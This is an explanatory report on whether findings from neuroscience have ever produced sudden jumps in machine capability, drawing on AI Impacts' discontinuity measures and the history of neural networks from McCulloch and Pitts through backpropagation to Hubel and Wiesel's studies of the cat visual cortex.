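# Has neuroscience ever produced sudden jumps in machine capability?

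## What counts as a sudden jump, and what counts as coming from neuroscience

Neuroscience is the study of the brain and nervous system. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what otherwise takes a mind, such as recognising a face or holding a conversation. Researchers in the two fields have traded ideas since the 1940s, and many credit neuroscience with some of the best-known methods in AI. Determining whether ideas from neuroscience ever made machines suddenly better requires a way to measure how sudden an improvement was and a rule for deciding where a method came from.

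Forecasters ask about abruptness because it determines how much warning people get. According to Discover Magazine, a steady rise in machine ability could give societies time to adapt, while a very capable AI that appeared overnight could cause huge problems. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of abrupt change across the history of technology, says that an advanced AI that came with a large jump would arguably be more likely to arrive sooner than predicted, shift power between groups, and be dangerous. The chance of a jump also affects which research is useful. People can extend today's curves to estimate when they will reach human level if progress is smooth, but work on preparation and early warning matters more if a jump is likely.

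Brain research is one possible source of a jump that no one could predict from existing trends. The scenario to check against the historical record is one in which a laboratory works out how the brain does something, engineers copy the method, and a capability arrives years earlier than expected.

### Networks, benchmarks and ablations

Most of the methods in that record are neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, which engineers call neurons because they loosely resemble the cells of the brain. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function:

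output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that shifts the total. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. In a network that handles images, the early layers may respond to edges and the later ones to whole faces.

Training sets the weights, so nobody has to write them by hand. The network processes an example, and an algorithm compares its output with the desired one and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the weights store what the network has learned. "Deep learning" means training a network this way when it has many layers.

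Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Scores from successive years show a trend, but a benchmark can hide a jump when systems score near its maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes this happening with two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both scored close to the maximum on several older tests of hacking skill and looked about equally good, but newer, harder tests showed a wide gap between them.

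An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what that part contributed. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) traces the technique to neuroscience research on fruit flies, vertebrates and humans, in which researchers used damage to the nervous system to learn how a brain is organised. According to Hütten, Hölken and colleagues in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), Newell introduced the term for technical systems, arguing that even engineers often do not know what each part of their own design does.

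Hütten and colleagues' results support this. They took a trained network that finds objects in photographs and set a random half of the weights in one component at a time to zero, repeating this a hundred times. Damaging the component that relates parts of the image to one another lowered the score for locating objects by 39 percentage points. Damaging the component that relates the network's candidate objects to one another had little effect. Both findings contradicted what the team had expected from the original designers' experiments, which involved removing parts before training.

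Ablations are valuable for methods described as brain-inspired. A network may contain one component that its designers took from neuroscience and ten that they did not, and only an ablation can show which of them produced the gain. Hütten and colleagues caution that researchers often run ablations to justify a design they have already chosen, so the published ones are not always neutral.

### How to measure a jump in years

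AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would expect from extending the earlier trend. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years earlier the result came than it would have at the old rate of progress.

The procedure runs as follows. The researchers collect suggestions of technologies that might have leapt forward. For each they pick a specific measure, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day, and gather historical figures for it. At every data point they decide what the trend had been up to then and work out its yearly rate. They then compare the actual progress with the progress that rate would have produced:

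jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ yearly rate − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. That is 200 units of progress, or 100 years' worth at the old rate. Only five years passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large.

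AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out several finer rules that affect the answers. A point can count as a jump only if at least two earlier points establish a trend. The researchers treat trends as straight lines or exponential curves (growth by a constant percentage) unless the data very clearly follow some other shape. Because the formula subtracts the years that passed, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of catching up does not count as a jump. If progress speeds up for good, the researchers generally start a new, faster trend at the third point, so later results must beat the new pace to count.

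In the last step, a researcher judges whether each jump clearly departs from a well-established trend, and calls it "robust" if it does. This judgement is needed because some data are so sparse or noisy that a point far from the trend line should not be surprising.

The size of a jump depends on which curve is used to describe the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a summary by the project's lead researcher, reports that the ship was around 400 years early against an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a definite date, and against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Judging a claimed jump in AI likewise requires knowing the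 shape of the earlier trend.

### How often jumps happen

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of them contained at least one jump of ten years or more.

| | All jumps of 10+ years | Jumps of 100+ years | Robust jumps | Robust jumps of 100+ years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

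Ten events, none of them related to AI, account for the 14 jumps in the last column, because one event can cause jumps in several measures. The events are the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

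The percentages in the table look high, but they don't carry over to technology in general. AI Impacts gathered around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt shapes. People asked for such examples are more likely to think of the telegraph than of a product that improved by three per cent a year for a century, so the sample will contain a larger share of jumpy trends than technology as a whole. The 53 and 32 per cent are therefore only upper bounds, and rough ones, because the researchers covered some trends for short periods and may have missed jumps there.

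Grace also gives an average rate of about 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year. At that rate, a single trend has a roughly 8 per cent chance of containing one between 1943, when the history of neural networks begins, and 2026. This figure is too high for an ordinary trend because of how the trends were selected. But it may be too low for a modern trend, because the average includes ancient building heights, and most of the jumps date from after 1800, when records are better and progress is faster.

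Jumps were also more common in measures of a product's features, such as the size of a ship, which averaged 4.6 jumps per trend. Measures closer to how well a product does its job averaged 0.3, and none of those jumps were large, but there were only six such trends, so the evidence is thin. A typical AI benchmark looks more like the second kind of measure.

Grace also notes that 15 of the 38 trends changed their growth rate sharply at some time, and that in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace offers this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is often the first sign of faster growth, and the change in growth rate may matter more than the jump.

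Two of the trends, image recognition and chess, concern AI. In image recognition, AlexNet fell short of a ten-year jump in 2012. For chess, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. The ratings use the Elo scale, where the gap between two programs' ratings predicts the results of games between them. From 1984 to 2018 the best program's rating rose in nearly a straight line, with no jump of ten years or more. The ratings show no unusual rise in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

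A jump of four years' progress in 2008 does stand out. The association moved some programs to a much faster computer in the same period that a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists that had kept their hardware unchanged also recorded big rises at about that time, so better software explains part of the jump and better hardware another part. Anyone who credits a single idea with a jump in AI has to rule out this sort of coincidence, because new methods and new machines tend to arrive together.

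Ten years is also a long time in AI. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. That is not a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, yet Anthropic considered the model dangerous enough to start a programme worth more than $100 million to secure important software before others gained the same abilities. The same gain equals fewer years of progress in a faster-moving field. It is therefore better to give the size of each lead, because a yes-or-no verdict based on a ten-year threshold would leave out much of what forecasters want to know.

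### Trend breaks, surprises and first steps

People often use "sudden" for a break in a trend, a result that surprised forecasters, or the first progress on a measure that had been at zero. A result can be sudden in one of these senses but not the others, as AI Impacts' cases show.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. The shortest time in which a weapon could travel between Moscow and New York fell from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of about 500 years of progress in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. But a missile that coasts unpowered for most of its flight must travel at several thousand knots to cover that distance, and rocket speeds had been rising faster than aircraft speeds. Grace points out that anyone following both trends could have forecast that the speed record would break from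 its trend as soon as rockets had the range.

In superconductors, the discovery that astonished theorists was a smaller jump than the one that followed it. Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below some threshold temperature, and physicists had taken a 1957 theory to rule out thresholds above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 a ceramic reached roughly that level. The discovery won a Nobel Prize, but AI Impacts puts it only 26 years ahead of trend. The larger jump, of 140 years, came the following year with a related material that worked at over 90 kelvin. By then physicists already knew that ceramics were worth trying.

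Showing that a trend broke requires a series of measurements from before the event, and showing that the event was a surprise requires forecasts written before it. People's memories of having been astonished are a poor substitute for those forecasts.

Measures that start from zero can produce meaningless jumps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of the Xootr, a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number of Xootrs in the world went from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress at the previous flat rate. AI Impacts sets such cases aside and suggests that an important novelty should show up in some broader measure that people had already been improving. The same check is useful for AI, where "the first machine to do X" is a common kind of headline. If other programs were already doing something close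 to X a little less well, the first success may be a small step.

A threshold can also turn smooth progress into a jump. According to Grace, the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that ocean liners reached six years later. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend, but it could fly only hundreds of feet. Aircraft kept improving without affecting the record for crossings until 1919, when one finally crossed at about four times the speed of the best liner. An AI method might likewise improve for years while it is still too weak to compete, and then seem to appear suddenly.

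### What it takes to come from neuroscience

*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) calls neuroscience "an essential driver" of progress in AI. Its 27 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the leading figures in deep learning. The paper cites John von Neumann, who drew on what was known of the brain when he laid out the design of the modern computer. It also cites David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, whose studies of vision in cats inspired convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. According to the paper, insights into animal behaviour and neural activity also directly inspired reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

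Zador and colleagues are arguing for funding, and they cover these examples in a few sentences, naming a source for each method without tracing how the design followed from it. They concede that the guidance AI now takes from neuroscience often rests on decades-old findings, and they think the two fields exchange ideas far less than they used to. They see this as a missed opportunity, but a sceptic could see it as a sign that engineers stopped needing the help.

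The psychologist Gershman (2024) is such a sceptic, and he makes a general objection in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* AI researchers usually say they want the brain's computational principles, not its anatomical details. But someone who records the firing of neurons cannot find those principles in the measurements without some prior idea of what structure to look for. Running the data through an algorithm does not help, because a person still has to interpret the output.

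Gershman says the prior ideas come mostly from outside biology. Neuroscientists based their models of efficient coding on Claude Shannon's information theory. They used Fourier analysis, the mathematics of splitting a signal into waves, to model how the visual system handles fine and coarse patterns, and statistical physics to build an influential family of models of memory. Biologists did not invent any of this mathematics by observing neurons.

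Gershman accepts that inspiration from biology has to be loose, since copying every detail of a brain is neither feasible nor sensible. But he thinks this looseness risks making the word "inspiration" meaningless. Somebody still has to choose which details to copy, and choosing requires having a computational theory first.

The argument is strong against the idea that researchers can read an algorithm directly from brain data, but weaker against the idea that such data can help at all. A researcher who already has five candidate theories may learn from a recording which one the brain uses, which could save years of work. Gershman's examples also concern what neuroscience took from mathematics, so they don't establish what AI took from neuroscience. That question has to be answered separately for each method, and it helps to distinguish three relationships.

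Derivation is the strongest link to neuroscience. It means that a finding about the brain supplied the algorithm or an essential part of it. The mathematics may come from elsewhere, as Gershman would insist, but the mechanism must match something neuroscientists had already found, and there should be evidence that the designers used that finding. Ideally, an ablation also shows that the gain in capability depends on the borrowed part.

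Loose inspiration means that brain research suggested a direction, but engineers found the algorithm themselves. The brain's example may have persuaded them that the problem could be solved, or that networks of simple units were worth the effort. This can be a real contribution, but it is very hard to measure because nobody knows what the engineers would have tried without it.

Convergence covers cases where engineers and neuroscientists reach the same mechanism separately, or where engineers reach it first. Gershman recommends looking for convergence because, when engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain, the algorithm is more likely to be on the right track, though such evidence is neither necessary nor sufficient. The match can guide later work, but it cannot explain a capability that machines already had.

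"Neuroscience" also needs a definition. *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, 2017), written while Hassabis was leading the AI company DeepMind, uses the word in its widest sense, which includes psychology. By that definition, an idea that came from watching animals learn counts, even if nobody had examined an animal's brain. This definition is reasonable because it gives the claim for neuroscience its best chance. But an advance that came from behavioural experiments is not evidence that recording from neurons improves machine capability, so this report should count the two separately.

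The lag between a brain finding and the first large gain in capability has two parts. The first runs from the finding to the first method that used it, and the second from that method to the gain. Zador and colleagues describe a "multi-decade gap" between Hubel and Wiesel's discoveries and the use of convolutional networks in modern machine learning, and suggest that the poor alignment of the two fields might explain it. That gap includes both parts of the lag. A shortage of people trained in both fields could well delay the first part. The second may have depended more on faster computers and larger collections of data, which neuroscience would not have sped up.

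The second part of the lag matters more to forecasters worried about warning time. If a method is published twenty years before it produces a large gain, anyone who looks has a chance to see the gain coming. Forecasters would have almost no warning if a brain finding became an algorithm and then produced a large gain within a few months.

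## 1943 to 1990: model neurons, the perceptron and the return of neural networks

### The model neuron of 1943

The artificial neuron began as a simplified description of a real one. Abraham's history of the idea, *(Physio)logical Circuits*, traces it to a collaboration between the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts. Their 1943 paper, *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, started from what physiologists then knew about nerve cells. A nerve cell fires either a full impulse or none. It fires when enough of the synapses on it (the junctions where other cells make contact) are active within about a quarter of a millisecond. Some synapses instead stop the receiving cell from firing. A signal takes more than half a millisecond to cross a synapse.

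Their model neuron has two states, firing (1) and silent (0), and time moves in steps of one synaptic delay. The neuron fires if the number of active excitatory synapses reaches a fixed threshold and no inhibitory synapse is active. For example, a neuron with a threshold of 2 and one excitatory synapse each from cells A and B fires only if both cells fire, so it computes "A and B". With two excitatory synapses from each cell, either cell alone can reach the threshold, and the neuron computes "A or B". Adding an inhibitory synapse from B changes this to "A and not B".

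McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of these cells can compute a very wide class of logical statements about which inputs fired and when. As an example, they designed a small network that reproduces an illusion in which a cold object feels warm if it touches the skin for only a moment.

The model could not learn. Its connections were fixed, and every excitatory synapse counted the same. McCulloch and Pitts knew that thresholds drift in real neurons and that experience changes the brain permanently. They argued that any network that changes has an equivalent with fixed connections, but said neither of them thought this equivalence explained the changes. They also sketched a learning rule in which a dormant connection becomes a working synapse if it is active when the receiving cell fires, but they used it only to prove that a fixed loop of neurons could have the same effect.

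The threshold unit was derived from neuroscience. Edgar Adrian had established the all-or-nothing behaviour of nerve fibres in the 1910s and 1920s, roughly 15 to 30 years before the model. The model's logic came from philosophers, chiefly Rudolf Carnap, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead.

It is hard to find a machine capability that followed from the McCulloch-Pitts paper. The strongest candidate is the computer itself. According to The Transmitter's essay *NeuroAI*, the paper was the only work John von Neumann cited in his 1945 design for the EDVAC computer. He used its model neurons as a notation for the machine's logical parts, which the builders made from vacuum tubes. The notation helped him describe the design clearly, but it is weak evidence that the machine's speed or usefulness came from brain research. Engineers could already build logic gates without knowing about neurons,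 because Claude Shannon had shown in the late 1930s that electrical switches can carry out logic.

### Hebb's rule and the perceptron

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in *The Organization of Behavior* that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or chemical change makes the first cell better at firing the second. Modellers usually write this as

change in weight = η × (activity of sending cell) × (activity of receiving cell)

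where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Hebb offered the rule as a conjecture. Direct support came only in 1973, when Timothy Bliss and Terje Lømo reported that bursts of stimulation strengthened synapses in rabbits for hours. The formula also has a practical flaw, because activity strengthens connections and stronger connections produce more activity, so the weights grow without limit unless something holds them back.

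Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, turned these ideas into a machine. In *The Perceptron* (1958), he named Hebb and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had written a theory of perception, as the most suggestive influences on his work. But he thought writers like these had been too inexact for anyone to tell whether their systems would work.

The perceptron had three sets of units. Sensory units detected light. Each association unit received connections from a random selection of sensory units and fired if the sum of their signals reached a threshold. Response units added up weighted signals from the association units and gave the answer. Only these weights could change. The random wiring reflected a belief among brain researchers of the time that the fine connections of the cortex are largely random.

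In his first learning rules, association units mostly gained strength by being active, much as Hebb had suggested. The rule that made the perceptron famous followed in 1960:

change in weight = η × (correct output − actual output) × input

Suppose the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.4, and the unit fires if the weighted total is at least zero. The total is −0.2, so the unit does not fire. If it should have fired, and η is 0.5, the first and third weights each rise by 0.5, to 0.7 and 0.1, while the second stays the same because its input was 0. With the same inputs, the total is now 0.8 and the unit fires. Rosenblatt proved that if any set of weights can sort the examples correctly, this procedure will find one in a finite number of steps. Marvin Minsky, later the perceptron's best-known critic, told an interviewer that he had not believed the claim at first and admired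 Rosenblatt for guessing it.

The rule differs from Hebb's in that it replaces the activity of the receiving cell with an error, so somebody outside the network has to supply the correct answer. No finding about the brain prompted that change. In the same year Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, electrical engineers at Stanford, independently published a very similar rule, which adjusts weights in proportion to the size of the error. Widrow's group and another at the Stanford Research Institute also left out the random wiring, which Rosenblatt had taken from anatomy, and their machines still learned to classify patterns. This is about as close as the period comes to an ablation, and it suggests that error correction mattered more than random wiring.

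The perceptron was therefore loosely inspired by neuroscience, and its first design came nine years after Hebb's book. Rosenblatt (1962) called it "first and foremost a brain model", but in a second article of 1958, written for his laboratory's magazine, he had conceded that nobody had yet demonstrated a biological counterpart to the machine's memory trace, the lasting change in a unit's strength.

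### What the machine could do

That magazine article announced a machine that would perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". Rosenblatt thought it could in principle read handwriting and obey spoken commands, and that later versions might translate speech or travel on spacecraft and describe what they found. In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the Navy, which was funding the work, expected a machine that would walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* recalls a headline from five days later, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself".

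The purpose-built machine did not exist yet. Reporters saw an ordinary IBM 704 computer simulate a small perceptron, which learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after about fifty tries. Rosenblatt's own figures were more modest than the headlines. He calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units for each of two answers would classify a new square or circle correctly 85 per cent of the time after seeing 100 squares and 100 circles. He also warned readers not to expect practical uses soon, and noted in *The Perceptron* that the machine would struggle with relations, such as naming the object to the left of a square.

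The hardware version, the Mark I, had 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid, 512 association units and eight response units. Murray (1961), in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, reported tests of whether the machine could help search aerial photographs. The grid was too coarse for real photographs and recorded no shades of grey, so the team used silhouettes traced from photographs instead. Each shape stayed upright but could appear anywhere in the field of view.

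| What the Mark I had to find | Targets detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Letter X among nine other letters | 100% | 59% |
| X among simple shapes, lines and dots | 100% | 17% |
| Ship against a cluttered background | 83% | 12% |
| Aircraft inside a protective enclosure | 92% | 6% |

In the first test, the machine mistook every E and O for an X. Murray could reduce the false alarms by showing the machine each image in four positions and also training it on some wrong examples. The trials were small, with the ship appearing in clutter only 24 times.

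Other machines were already reading text commercially. Heasly (1957), in *Character Sensing As An Input To Machine Translation*, described readers that processed oil-company credit slips and customers' addresses for a *Reader's Digest* book club, punching what they read onto cards at 100 to 180 cards a minute. Engineers had specified the features these machines used to recognize characters. A capital E, for instance, produces one long vertical line on the left, followed by three horizontal strokes.

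The comparison isn't exact. Heasly worked for the manufacturer and gave no error rates, and his customers made the task easier by printing account numbers in a special typeface, with a check digit that let the machine restore one unreadable figure. The Mark I had to handle shapes in any position. But anyone who needed a machine to read letters in 1960 would have bought one of Heasly's. George Nagy, who took his doctorate under Rosenblatt, concedes in *Frank Rosenblatt, my distinguished advisor* (2011) that commercial reading machines came years before the Mark I. He says that praising the Mark I for recognising letters therefore misses the point, and that it was new because it learned from its mistakes.

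### The exclusive-or problem

In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines cannot do. The standard illustration is "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Suppose a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b gives 1 when its total is above zero. It would have to satisfy four conditions:

| x₁ | x₂ | Wanted output | Condition |
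|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. The two inequalities cannot both hold, so no weights will work, however long the training lasts.

Adding a hidden layer, a layer of units between the inputs and the output, solves the problem. One hidden unit computes "or", firing when x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, and another computes "and", firing when the sum is at least 2. The output unit fires when "or" minus "and" is at least 1. It therefore fires for inputs 1 and 0, where the difference is 1 − 0 = 1, but does not fire for inputs 1 and 1, where the difference is 1 − 1 = 0.

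IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026) dates this solution to about fifteen years after Rosenblatt's death in 1971. That date is right for the training method, but McCulloch and Pitts could have wired up a network to compute exclusive-or in 1943. Rosenblatt's perceptron also had a middle layer, and with a suitable association unit for every pattern it could represent any classification. Minsky and Papert's theorems concern perceptrons in which each association unit connects to only part of the image. A perceptron can tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even, which is exclusive-or extended to many inputs, only if at least one unit connects to every point. Each association unit in the Mark I had at most 40 connections to the machine's 400 sensors.

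Nobody had a good way to train the middle layer, because when the output is wrong, it is not obvious which hidden unit caused the error. According to Lehigh University's catalogue note on *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, the book's critique had a huge effect and made neural networks an unpopular subject for a time. Widrow's group renamed its device from the "adaptive linear neuron" to the "adaptive linear element".

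### Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines

Much of what revived neural networks came from physics. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that works as a memory. Every unit connects to every other, and each is in state +1 or −1. To store a set of patterns, the network multiplies the states of each pair of units in every pattern and adds up the results to get the weight between them. The weight is positive if the two units tend to agree and negative if they tend to disagree. This is close to Hebb's rule, but it also strengthens the connection between two units that are both "off" (−1), which Hebb had not proposed.

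Hopfield then gave each overall state of the network an energy:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the states of two units, wᵢⱼ is the weight between them, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different units. If the units update one at a time, each taking the sign of its total input, the energy can never rise. The network settles at a local minimum of the energy, and the stored patterns are such minima. For example, if four units store the single pattern +1, −1, +1, −1, the energy of that state is −6. Flipping one unit raises the energy to 0, but that unit flips back the next time it updates. The network can return a whole pattern when given part of one (Kuzovkin, 2020, *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models*).

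The valleys start to merge if the network stores too many patterns. Hopfield found a limit of about 0.15 patterns per unit in simulations, and physicists soon calculated a value near 0.14. A network of 1,000 units can therefore hold about 140 random patterns, using nearly 500,000 weights. An ordinary computer of 1982 could have stored the same patterns as a list of 140,000 bits and searched for the closest match, so the network offered no gain over existing methods as a practical memory.

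Hopfield took the learning rule from the Hebbian tradition, 33 years after Hebb's book. The energy function came from the physics of magnets, in which neighbouring atoms also settle into patterns of agreement. The function requires the connection from neuron A to neuron B to equal the one from B to A, which is not generally true of real neurons. Gershman counts this family of memory models among the contributions of statistical physics to neuroscience.

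Geoffrey Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and David Ackley extended the idea in the mid-1980s with the Boltzmann machine, which they named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. It adds hidden units and chance. A unit switches on with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−ΔE/T)), where ΔE is how much the energy would fall if it did and T is a "temperature" that sets the amount of randomness. Occasional uphill moves let the network escape from shallow valleys. The learning rule compares two conditions:

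change in weight = η × (how often both units are on with data present − how often both are on when the network runs freely)

The first term is Hebb's rule. The second subtracts whatever the network would produce anyway, so learning stops when its free-running behaviour matches the data. Each connection needs information only about the two units it joins, which appealed to people who hoped to explain the brain. But the network had to settle many times before each change of weights, so training was extremely slow. The early demonstrations were toy problems, such as passing one of four signals through two hidden units, but they showed that a general rule could train hidden units, which many readers of Minsky and Papert had come to doubt. About two decades later, in 2006, a simplified version helped to train deeper networks.

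### Backpropagation

The method that lasted was backpropagation. It treats the network's error as a quantity to minimise and uses calculus to work out how much each weight contributes to it. For a single output the error is

error = ½ (correct output − actual output)²

The network first runs forwards to produce an output. The algorithm then computes an error signal for the output unit, which is the difference between the correct and actual outputs multiplied by the slope of the unit's response. It passes this signal back through each connection to the hidden units, multiplying it by the connection's weight and then by the slope of the hidden unit's response. Every weight then changes by η × (error signal at the receiving unit) × (activity of the sending unit).

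Suppose the output is 0.6 when it should be 1, an error of 0.4. With the S-shaped response curve that was usual in the 1980s, the slope at 0.6 is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the output's error signal is 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096. A hidden unit with an activity of 0.5 has a slope of 0.25. If it connects to the output with a weight of 0.5, its error signal is 0.096 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.012. This is positive, so training adjusts the unit's incoming weights to make it slightly more active next time.

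Backpropagation depends on the slope of each unit's response, and the 1943 neuron doesn't have a usable one. Its output jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold and has a slope of zero everywhere else, so no error signal could pass back through it. To use backpropagation, researchers had to drop the all-or-nothing response that McCulloch and Pitts had taken from physiology.

The mathematics is the chain rule of calculus, and several people applied it independently. Nagy credits Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho, who worked on the control of systems such as aircraft, with the method in 1969. He finds no sign that Rosenblatt considered following the slope of a squared error. Paul Werbos proposed the method for neural networks in 1974. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams introduced the version that caught on, which built on Widrow and Hoff's rule.

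According to Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024), the psychologist Rumelhart and his colleague Jay McClelland wanted to explain, for example, why people recognise a letter faster inside a word than in a random string. McClelland had a background in sensory physiology, and recordings from single neurons in cats had persuaded him that perception is continuous and sensitive to context. So brain research helped convince one member of the group that networks were worth studying. Rumelhart derived the algorithm itself after Hinton suggested making error reduction an explicit goal. "No one ever thought it captured an accurate view of how the brain works," McClelland says.

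### Crick's objection and the replies

Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA before turning to neuroscience, pressed this point in *Nature* in 1989. He knew the work well, having contributed to a chapter on the cortex for the 1986 volumes that set out the theories of Rumelhart and McClelland's group. Crick objected that backpropagation would need precise error signals to travel quickly backwards along the fibres that carry impulses forwards, which nobody had observed. He also noted that a unit in these networks can excite some neighbours and inhibit others, whereas a real cortical neuron generally does one or the other.

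Separate return fibres could carry the errors, but each return connection would have to match the strength of its forward partner, and there is no obvious way for two synapses to stay matched. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found that small networks could learn without this match. They sent errors back through fixed random weights, and the forward weights gradually adjusted until the random feedback became useful. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that this and related schemes performed much worse than ordinary backpropagation on harder image collections. In 2020 Lillicrap, Hinton and others proposed that the brain might approximate backpropagation another way, with feedback connections nudging neurons' activity and the size of the nudge serving as the error.

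These replies weaken Crick's claim that the brain cannot do anything similar to backpropagation, but the algorithm still came from engineering. If neuroscientists one day confirm that the cortex sends errors backwards, they will have found a method in the brain that engineers had already developed independently.

### A jump or a start from zero

By 1990 a few neural network results could be compared with those of rival methods. In 1987 Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained a network, NETtalk, to pronounce English text. After training on a transcript of one speaker's informal speech, it gave the right sound for 78 per cent of the letters in a new passage. DECtalk, a commercial system that used hand-written rules and a dictionary, was already on sale and pronounced text more accurately. The same had been true of Heasly's reading machines and the Mark I.

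Backgammon was an exception. Gerald Tesauro's Neurogammon, which used backpropagation to learn from moves chosen by an expert, won all five of its matches against other programs at the 1989 Computer Olympiad in London, though it lost to a human expert at the same event. This was a real lead over hand-written programs in one game, but it can't be converted into years of progress because there was no regular series of earlier scores to compare it with.

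The Mark I was among the first machines to classify images after learning from examples, so there is little earlier record against which to judge the size of its gain. At reading print, it fell short of equipment that businesses already used. Some of the results surprised experts, as the convergence theorem surprised Minsky, but there is no evidence here of a discontinuity in capability.

The period produced an algorithm that later became very important. According to Stanford HAI, about 25 years passed between the 1986 demonstrations and the first striking success in classifying photographs. McClelland attributes the delay to a lack of fast enough computers and large enough sets of examples. The algorithm was in print throughout that time, and anyone could have tried it on a bigger machine.

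## 1959 to 2012: from the visual cortex to AlexNet

In 2012, AlexNet became the first neural network to clearly beat its rivals at classifying photographs. It was trained with backpropagation, and its layout goes back to recordings from the brains of cats, so it is the strongest candidate for a jump in capability that came from neuroscience.

### Simple and complex cells in the cat

When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from the visual cortex in the late 1950s, physiologists already knew how cells in a cat's retina respond to light. A typical cell fires faster when light falls on the centre of a small round patch of the retina and slower when it falls on the surrounding ring, or the other way round. Hubel and Wiesel wanted to know what happens to these signals further along the visual pathway.

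For *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959), David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel placed fine tungsten electrodes in the cortex of 24 anaesthetised cats and shone spots and bars of light into the animals' eyes. They recorded several hundred cells and studied 45 closely, for two to nine hours each. Every cell had a receptive field, the region of the retina where light could change its firing. The regions that excited a cortical cell and those that inhibited it lay side by side instead of in rings.

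One cell responded weakly to a round spot of light, strongly to a vertical slit one degree wide and eight degrees long, and not at all to the same slit turned horizontal. This was because the vertical slit covered only the long excitatory strip of the cell's receptive field, whereas the horizontal slit covered a little of that strip and more of the inhibitory areas on either side, so excitation and inhibition cancelled.

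In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), they sorted 303 cells into two groups. The 233 "simple" cells had fields like the one just described, and needed a slit or edge at the right angle in the right place to respond. The 70 "complex" cells also needed the right angle, but the slit could fall anywhere within a wider area.

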